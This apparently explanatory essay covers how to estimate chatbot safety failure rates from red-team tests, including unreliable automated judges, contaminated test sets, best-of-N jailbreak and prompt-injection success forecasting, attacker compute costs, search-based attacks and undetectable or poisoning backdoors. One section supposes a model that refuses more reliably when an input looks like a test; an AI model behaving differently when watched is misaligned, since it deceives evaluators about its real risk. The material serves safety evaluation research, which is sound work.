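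*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. Another automated judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than chance. On a common measure of how well a judge separates the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the judge JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

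Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

Each of these answers had already triggered one judge, which made them harder than average to judge, so the result does not show that judges are near chance on ordinary answers. It is mainly evidence of false alarms, which make a system look less safe than it is. Suppose a chatbot complies with 0.1% of harmful requests and a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its safe answers. The measured failure rate is then about 0.6%, and five out of six flags are mistaken. People can correct this fairly easily by reading the flagged answers.

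Missed harm is more dangerous because it makes the ceiling too low, and the study did not measure it, since nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers, a test of 3,000 requests with no flags supports a ceiling of 0.2%, not 0.1%. Measuring how much a judge misses takes a lot of reading. If people read 300 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three up to 1% of unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is ten times the 0.1% ceiling. Reading all 3,000 would be enough, but that means grading the whole test by hand.

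An easier option is to give the judge answers already known to be harmful, perhaps from a model without safeguards, and count how many it flags. This estimates the judge's catch rate only on those answers, which may be more blatantly harmful than the rare failures of a well-trained chatbot.

### Prompts the model has seen before

Developers may train on public test sets, deliberately or not. If they do, the test prompts are no longer a fair sample of what the model will face, even if a tester picks them at random from the set.

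*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best guardrail overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

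Young notes that this does not prove that the guardrails had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts also differed in style, and Young wrote them to be hard to detect. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while hundreds of the public ones were harmless. This difference in mix accounts for most of the fall in some scores. LlamaGuard-3-8B let most prompts through, so it classified 97.3% of harmless prompts correctly but only 21.8% of harmful ones. Its overall accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, which is roughly what the change in mix alone would produce. But the mix cannot explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught 82.0% of all the harmful prompts.

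Whatever the cause, a confidence interval would not have revealed the problem. With 1,300 prompts, the margin of error around 91.0% is less than two percentage points, but it accounts only for random variation in which prompts were drawn. A developer can reduce the risk by writing new test prompts after training has finished and keeping them private. But new prompts support a claim about future traffic only if they resemble that traffic, and prompts written to be difficult generally don't.

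### When the test changes the behaviour

A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Test prompts often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy wording or a harmful request without context. If a model refuses more reliably when an input looks like a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

This resembles Martin's electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, because in both cases the test produces the behaviour the tester hoped to find.

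The comparison is inexact because the electro-fink is separate from the wire and changes it, whereas a model that detects a test stays the same and responds to a feature of its input. Lewis's repair is to consider what a thing would do if it kept its intrinsic properties. This works for the wire but not for the model, which keeps all its intrinsic properties during the test. The proportional account describes the problem better, because inputs that look like tests are only one group of cases and the test draws too heavily on them.

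Suppose a chatbot complies with 0.01% of harmful requests that look like tests and 1% of those that do not. If 90% of the developer's test requests look like tests, the measured failure rate will be about 0.11%. If only 5% of the harmful requests in real use look like tests, the actual failure rate will be about 0.95%, almost nine times as high. A larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.11%. BEAVER would not help either, since it would compute accurate bounds for prompts that the chatbot treats as tests.

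The developer can check how recognisable the tests are by mixing test requests with real ones and seeing whether people, or another model, can tell them apart. If they can't, the chatbot is less likely to recognise the tests, although it may notice something they missed. The developer can also grade a random sample of real conversations after release. These contain no tests to recognise, and they come from the traffic that the claim is about. This evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the chatbot, but it can show whether the ceiling published beforehand was right.

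## Estimating failure when an attacker tries many times

A chatbot that passes all 3,000 random tests probably complies with fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests sent once. But an attacker whose request fails can resend or reword it, so a defender also needs to know the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

### The same risk on every attempt

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

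1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 1% for ten attempts, 10% for 100, 50% for 693 and 63% for 1,000. An attacker needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success. Making the chatbot ten times safer therefore means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may matter little if they are automated.

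The attempts can come from different people. If 1,000 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 63%, and that person can share the answer.

Evaluators usually report the attack success rate at N, the share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches within N attempts. A goal is something the attacker wants from the chatbot, such as a particular piece of dangerous information, and the attacker may word each attempt differently. If every goal has the same risk p on every attempt, the formula gives this rate directly.

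### When some goals are harder than others

The uniform chatbot has a 0.1% chance of complying each time it receives any request. The weak-spot chatbot always complies with the same one in 1,000 requests and always refuses the rest, so the two have the same average failure rate. If each request is a separate goal and an attacker sends each one 1,000 times, the attacker reaches about 63% of the goals against the uniform chatbot but only 0.1% against the weak-spot chatbot, all on the first attempt.

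The comparison changes if the attacker would accept any harmful answer. An attacker who works through the list of requests is certain to succeed against the weak-spot chatbot within 1,000 attempts, and needs about 500 on average. Against the uniform chatbot, 1,000 attempts have only a 63% chance of success. Unequal risk across requests can therefore make it easier to get some harmful answer, even while it protects against attackers who want particular ones.

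These two chatbots also show the lowest and highest attack success rates that the same average can produce. If the average chance of success on one attempt is p, and attempts at each goal are independent, the attack success rate after N attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N. Differences in risk between goals can only bring the rate below the upper limit, because extra attempts add little on easy goals and the hardest goals still tend to fail.

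The upper limit on the failure rate from the 3,000 clean tests also gives an upper limit for repeated attempts. With 95% confidence, someone who keeps sending requests like those in the test will achieve at most 1% of their goals within ten attempts, 10% within 100 and 63% within 1,000. To show with the same confidence that they will achieve at most 1% within 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a single-attempt limit of about 0.001%, which takes 300,000 clean tests.

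Real results can fall well below the upper limit. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model tested against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. We would expect this shortfall if some goals were much harder than others, although similarity between attempts could also have contributed.

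A single-attempt rate is therefore compatible with a wide range of failure rates over many attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% rate in Gray Swan's chemical-weapons tests, for example, implies only that the rate at 100 independent attempts is between 1.4% and 76%. Readers often have only the single-attempt rate. VentureBeat compared how four developers documented prompt-injection tests in spring 2026, and only Anthropic showed results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

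### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the rate at large N from a small test. The method, SABER, assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of θ is α/(α + β), and a small α means many goals have a θ close to zero.

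The share of goals still unreached after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N. Feng and colleagues calculate it with an integral, but we can get the same answer by following the goals one attempt at a time. The first attempt succeeds on a share α/(α + β) of the goals. The goals that survive are harder on average, so the second attempt succeeds on a smaller share of them. For a Beta distribution, the average chance of success among goals that have survived j attempts is exactly α/(α + β + j). The share still unreached after N attempts is therefore the product

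β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

When j is large, each factor is close to 1 − α/j. The logarithm of the product then falls by about α/j at each step, and these steps add up to roughly α × ln N. The share of goals unreached is therefore approximately

c × N^(−α),

where c is a constant that depends on α and β.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, c is about 1.69. The table compares this distribution with equal risk at the same average.

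| Attempts per goal | Goals reached, equal risk of 9.1% | Goals reached, Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |

With equal risk, the attacker passes 99% within 49 attempts. With the Beta distribution, 49 attempts reach only about 65% of goals, and a goal that has survived 100 attempts has on average a 0.4% chance of falling to the next one. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unreached share to about 40% of what it was. A larger α makes success grow faster with N. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

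The power law does not require a Beta distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average follows a power law if, and under mild conditions only if, the distribution of θ has a power-law shape near zero. They also checked individual prompts in data from attacks on several well-known models. Each prompt followed the simple repeated-attempt formula, and the slower growth appeared only in the average, because a few very hard prompts dominated it. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average, and its overall success rate rose faster than a power law.

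#### How well the forecasts did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They ran 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They then used SABER to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 of those attempts per request. In its main version, SABER multiplies the measured share of requests for which all 100 attempts failed by (100/1,000)^α. For example, if that share were 26% and α were 0.4, SABER would forecast that attacks would still have failed on about 10% of requests after 1,000 attempts.

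The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12.04 points. If a request had no successes in the small test, this method predicts a zero chance of success however many attempts are made. But a request with a true success chance of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% probability of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% probability of at least one in 1,000.

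More attempts can also change which attack method a defender should worry about most. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, ADV-LLM did better than Text Augmentation on a single attempt, but Text Augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, Text Augmentation succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Which of two models is safer can also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. The fitted curves imply that, with the same judge, one attempt at Text Augmentation succeeds about 15% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 5% against Llama-3.1-8B. At 1,000 attempts, however, the attacker reached 93% of goals against GPT-4.1-mini and 98% against Llama. A customer choosing between the two models therefore needs to know how many attempts an attacker is likely to make.

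#### Where SABER can go wrong

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests almost always failed or almost always succeeded, but the forecasts were still fairly accurate. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and the largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate and leave its cause for future work.

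SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach 95% of goals. In one case it predicted 466 and the true number was 484, but in another it predicted 382 and the true number was 320. The second error is more dangerous for a defender because it makes the system look harder to break than it is.

A plain Beta distribution implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed at every goal. If a share π of goals is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. But a small test can't establish that a goal is unbreakable. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, there is a 99% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 will succeed.

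Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had earlier fitted the same kind of distribution in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, and they faced this limit of resolution because 10,000 attempts per problem could not measure single-attempt chances more finely than one in 10,000. They point out that leading AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude higher, where nobody has checked the method. When the testing budget is limited, they suggest running more of the tests on the hardest problems, because those determine the success rate at large N. An older method, which extends a straight line through the observed results on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%.

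The number of goals in a test matters as well as the number of attempts at each one. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. A test with 1,000 attempts at each of ten goals would measure the risk for those goals well but provide little information about how risk varies between goals.

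Mistakes by the judge also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, independently each time, it will report at least one success on 99% of goals within 1,000 attempts, even for a chatbot that never fails. In these experiments, the measured success rate of Text Augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B at 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. People who check the flagged answers should therefore start with goals that have only one or two reported successes.

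### Forecasting the worst of many queries

SABER estimates how many goals an attacker achieves by trying each one repeatedly. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method instead predicts how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be.

The estimate starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in 100 and the other one in a billion. A developer who measures these probabilities can learn about the risk even when the test produces no failures.

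Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one unwanted answer when each of n queries is sent once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). When they are all equal, this is the repeated-attempt formula.

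The three measures distinguish the uniform chatbot from the weak-spot chatbot, even though both have the same average failure rate. The table assumes that someone sends each of the 1,000 requests once.

| Measure | Uniform chatbot | Weak-spot chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

#### Extending the tail

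The largest elicitation probabilities in a deployment are usually higher than any in the test, so the developer has to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In extreme value theory, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions, one of which is the Gumbel distribution. If the largest score follows the Gumbel distribution, then among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

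On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, or 10^(−6), and the top 0.1% are above one in 10,000, or 10^(−4). If the exponent, which has shrunk by a third, does so again, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−2.67), or one in 460. For 100,000 queries the forecast is one in 60. A developer who saw only refusals in the test would have had no evidence of this risk.

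The straight line is an assumption. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel type but do not prove that language models produce it. When they estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many but not all of the results were close to a line. The forecast also depends heavily on which queries are in the test, because the fit uses only ten scores.

#### What the tests found

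The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking harmful information. Jones and colleagues divided the queries for each substance into small test sets of up to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any text. This reduced the computation needed, but it misses other equally harmful answers.

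Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a developer could still be badly misled about whether a failure would occur once in a thousand queries or once in a million.

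More reassuringly, the method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time and usually by more. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel method and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries, the error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel method and 2.5 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, as with the uniform chatbot.

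A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. That is better than guessing, but a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

The method is also useful when nobody is attacking the model. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those that businesses give a chatbot, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In this setting, a developer can more reasonably assume that future cases will resemble past ones, because businesses don't usually write instructions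 to make the chatbot misbehave.

### What the attempts cost

A count of attempts gives each one equal weight, although an attempt with a demanding method can use far more computing than one with a simple method. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the attacker's compute, in trillions of arithmetic operations. This approach follows classical computer security, which rates a system by the work needed to break it.

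For each number of attempts up to ten, the paper plots the share of goals reached against the average compute spent per goal. Its main measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average compute spent per goal when the attacker has first reached half of the goals. If the attacker doesn't reach half within ten attempts, the measure is recorded as infinite. A second measure, average efficiency, describes how much the risk rises per unit of compute.

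The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights, on 200 HarmBench goals. GCG is an attack that uses a lot of compute and needs access to a model's weights, while JailBroken uses little compute and doesn't need the weights. Compute is in trillions of operations.

| Model size (parameters) | Compute to 50% risk, GCG | Compute to 50% risk, JailBroken | Goals reached in ten attempts, GCG | Goals reached in ten attempts, JailBroken |
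|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as many resources to attack the largest model as the smallest, but JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as many. A developer who tested only with GCG could report a large improvement in robustness, while an attacker would use whichever method needs fewer resources. A claim about the resources an attacker needs should therefore be based on the least demanding attack known to work.

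Safety training had similarly uneven effects. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took somewhat more compute to attack with JailBroken, at 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. But it was easier to attack with GCG, reaching 50% risk at 189 trillion operations, while the original model never reached that level within ten attempts. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained version with JailBroken also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end. An average over all categories would therefore overstate the protection against cybercrime.

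These ratios are more informative than the running times, which were short. A full GCG run over 200 goals took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per goal. The faster attacks took less than 20 seconds per goal. Attacks on larger models would take longer, but a twentyfold increase from a few seconds would deter very few people. Someone who reuses an attack that another person found may also avoid most of the original computing time.

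*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in a single score. A success on the first attempt counts in full, a later success counts for less, and a failure counts as zero. The score is useful for comparing the efficiency of attacks, but it is a poor measure of danger. Instructions for a weapon are equally harmful whether the attacker got them on the first attempt or the fiftieth, and a low score could mean either that few attacks succeeded or that most succeeded slowly. Assessing the risk of severe harm therefore requires separate figures for success rate and effort.

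### When the attacker learns from failure

All these forecasts assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the test attempts. SABER's α and β apply to one set of goals, one attack method, one model and one judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that the forecast may change with a different set of goals. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse tests to non-adaptive adversaries, who do not change their queries in response to the model's answers. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that depend on the results of earlier attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues included one method that revises its requests after each answer, but they tested no attacks designed against a particular defence, which they expect would lower their estimates of robustness.

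When attempts come from a fixed source, each failure suggests that the goal is one of the hard ones, so the chance of success on the next attempt falls. In the Beta example, it falls from 9% to 0.4%. But an attacker who learns from a failure may have a better chance next time. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.01 after every failed attempt. The attacker then has an even chance of having succeeded after about 210 attempts, compared with 693 if the chance stayed at 0.1%. A deliberate search may improve much faster than that, and a test with a fixed source of attempts does not measure how fast.

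A developer can still publish such a forecast if it names the attack method used. For the Beta example, it might read: "With attack method A, 100 attempts per goal reached 74% of these goals, and we forecast 89% at 1,000 attempts with the same method." An attacker who uses another method, or changes method A after each failure, could exceed the forecast without proving it wrong.

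## Why random testing cannot rule out a failure found by search

Suppose a request drawn at random from a chatbot's traffic has a one-in-a-billion chance of making it comply when it should refuse. If the developer tests a million such requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 10^(−9))^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. If it sees none, the developer can use the rule of three to state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 3,000 times lower, but anyone who has one of the failing requests can send it whenever they like.

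Running more random tests lowers the ceiling on the failure rate only slowly. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure, and measuring a rate that low takes even more. According to *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating rare failures, measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million random runs. Those runs would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about ten. By the same reasoning, measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion runs.

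Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how rare a failure must be before random tests reveal little about its rate. Suppose a model fails either at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 random tests without a failure change the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two.

People can also reach rare cases without meaning harm. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies programs that a language model writes to simulate a game. One way to check such a program is to play many random games and compare its behaviour with the real rules. This check can easily miss an error in a rule that seldom comes up in random games. Skilled players steer towards the positions where that rule matters, so a program that passed the check may still be wrong in the games people play.

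### Feedback, structure and transfer

A lock with nine dials of ten digits has a billion combinations, so a random setting has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening it. If the lock gives no clue until it opens, a thief who never repeats a combination needs about 500 million attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 90 attempts, even though both locks would get the same score on a random test.

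The difference is how much the thief learns from each attempt. Identifying one combination out of a billion takes about 30 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first attempt on the silent lock yields about 31 billionths of a bit, because the lock was almost certain to stay shut.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries an attacker needs. In tests on seven models, attacks that used feedback followed this pattern closely. They took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about 100 when the attacker also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen when the attacker could read its full reasoning. Attacks that didn't use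 feedback took far more queries.

Feedback is useful only if the failures have some structure. Statisticians exploit such structure in subset simulation, the method that *SCARCE* builds on. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of milder ones, each fairly likely once the one before has happened. For example, a chance of one in a billion might be the product of nine chances of one in ten. With 1,000 independent runs for each step, 9,000 runs would estimate it to within about 30%. But the tester needs a way to tell which runs are getting closer to a failure, and jailbreaks have no natural measure of closeness. *SCARCE* tries to learn one from data.

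Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that search can find failures in far fewer trials than random testing. They trained programs to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing, then looked for starting poses that would make it fall. With random poses, it took a median of 110,000 trials to find a fall. Their search program learned which poses had toppled less well-trained versions of the robot, then tried the poses that looked most dangerous, and found a fall in a median of 33 trials. In a driving simulator, search reduced the median from 1,000 trials to five. These counts leave out the training runs that the search program learned from, but the developers already had that data.

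The search worked because of transfer, meaning that failures in one system also occur in another. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not be enough if the final versions failed in completely different ways from the earlier ones. Attackers can also use transfer by practising on a system they control. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small models with public weights and that then worked on leading systems. The developer of the leading system might see only the request that succeeds and none of the failed attempts made elsewhere.

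A developer can search in this way and still estimate the average failure rate. If a tester tries a dangerous pose 100 times as often as it would occur by chance, each fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall. Uesato and colleagues used this correction, called importance sampling, to estimate failure rates with far fewer trials. The correction is valid as long as the search has some chance of trying every pose that could cause a fall.

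### Errors that noise almost never hits

Geometry explains how an image classifier's errors can be very rare in random tests yet very close to ordinary images. The main results date from 2016 and 2019, but they are theorems and still hold.

An image with d colour values is a point in a space of d dimensions. A linear classifier divides that space with a flat boundary, and the shortest change that alters the label goes straight towards that boundary. Random noise is spread over all d dimensions, so a random step of length 1 typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1/√d. To alter the label, random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest change that does so. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this holds with high probability, up to a constant factor. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour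 values, so √d is about 388.

An attacker does not need control over every dimension. If the attacker can freely combine m random directions, the factor falls from √d to √(d/m), which is only 10 when m is 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues extended these results to boundaries with small curvature, and their estimates were accurate for the neural networks they tested.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a theorem that assumes nothing about the classifier. Suppose a tester adds random noise to an image, changing each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy images that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most

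−σ × Φ^(−1)(μ),

where Φ^(−1)(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For a given μ, errors are farthest from the typical noisy image when they fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other arrangement puts them at least as close.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ^(−1)(μ) is about −2.33, so at least half of the noisy images are within about 0.23 of an error. The noise has a length of about σ√d, which is 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Random noise causes an error only 1% of the time, but for at least half of the noisy images, a well-chosen further change less than a hundredth as long as the noise would cause one.

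The bound grows very slowly as errors become rarer:

| Share of noisy images with errors | Chance that a million random tests find none | Median distance to an error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 37% | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1% to one in a billion, raises the bound only from 0.23 to 0.60, still about 1/65 the length of the noise.

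The theorem gives distances from noisy images, not from the original one. For the original image, the same formula is exact if the classifier is linear and only approximate if it is a neural network. In two examples, the formula predicted errors at distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and a search program found them at 0.159 and 0.189. For the second image, a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

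Noise tests are still useful for refuting claims of worst-case robustness, because a classifier that often fails in noise must have errors close to most noisy images. Ford and colleagues checked several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None improved performance in noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about all of them.

The theorem does not apply directly to chatbots, because changes of wording do not follow a bell curve. But it does show that failures can be nearby even when the failure rate is low.

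### Failures that no efficient test can find

Search programs usually find errors near an image quickly because they can compute which changes bring the image closer to the boundary. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide failures from both search and random tests.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the program on applications withheld from training and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by altering it very slightly. The bank's random checks will miss the problem because such altered applications are extremely rare among ordinary ones.

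The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor with any training procedure, and no efficient black-box test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. In a black-box test, the tester can send inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. The tester can choose each input based on earlier outputs, so the theorem also covers adaptive search. Yet someone with the backdoor's key can make the model fail by slightly altering any input, and other people cannot learn to do this by studying examples of altered inputs.

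Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain simple types of model and under further cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even one with access to all the weights and training data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of secrecy is impossible for an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a hidden rule, a defender with enough similar examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be recovered.

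This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the dishonest trainer in the loan example controls more than the labels. It also doesn't make random testing sufficient, because Kaneko's defender needs access to the model's weights and examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a random test would almost never produce such an example.

Most real failures are probably accidents that nobody has hidden. This makes search more promising, since accidental failures often share features that a search can detect. A developer who trusts its own staff and suppliers therefore has less reason to worry about undetectable backdoors than a customer or regulator examining someone else's model. The theorem shows that black-box testing alone can never prove that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor, though it does not show that any particular model has one.

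### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety to the extent that it would probably have found a failure if there had been one. Kaur gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent searches all find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

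((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n.

Suppose "unsafe" means that a certain kind of failing request exists and "acceptable" means that none does, so q₀ is zero. The table shows how one unsuccessful test should change the view of someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a request existed.

| Test that found nothing | q₁ | Chance that a failing request exists |
|---|---|---|
| A million random requests, if failing requests have a weight of one in a billion | 0.1% | 49.97% |
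| A search that finds half of such failures | 50% | 33% |
| A search that finds 90% of such failures | 90% | 9% |
| Any efficient black-box search for an undetectable backdoor | Almost 0% | Almost 50% |

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety if acceptable models can also fail the test. In one of Kaur's examples, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by only a third, so a powerful attack is not necessarily an informative test.

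A developer can estimate q₁ by running the search on models known to have the failure. If the search finds the failure in 18 of 20 such models, the estimate is 90%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that q₁ is above 72%. If q₁ is 72%, the 9% in the table becomes 22%. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. The estimate can also be too high, because planted failures may be easier to find than accidental ones and because the model under examination might behave better when it detects a test.

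A search counts as one trial, however many requests it includes, because testers who learn from each reply are not making independent random draws. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 unsuccessful requests to Claude Fable 5.1 therefore do not justify the upper limit of about 0.05% on the failure rate that the rule of three would give for independent draws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem and suggests adapting corrections from ecology, where researchers also concentrate on places where they have already found something.

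*STADS* (2018) proposes interpreting a long automated test that has found no crashes by estimating the probability that the next generated input will make the program do something it has not done before. A low probability suggests that continuing the same test would reveal little. But someone who generates inputs differently might still find a crash.

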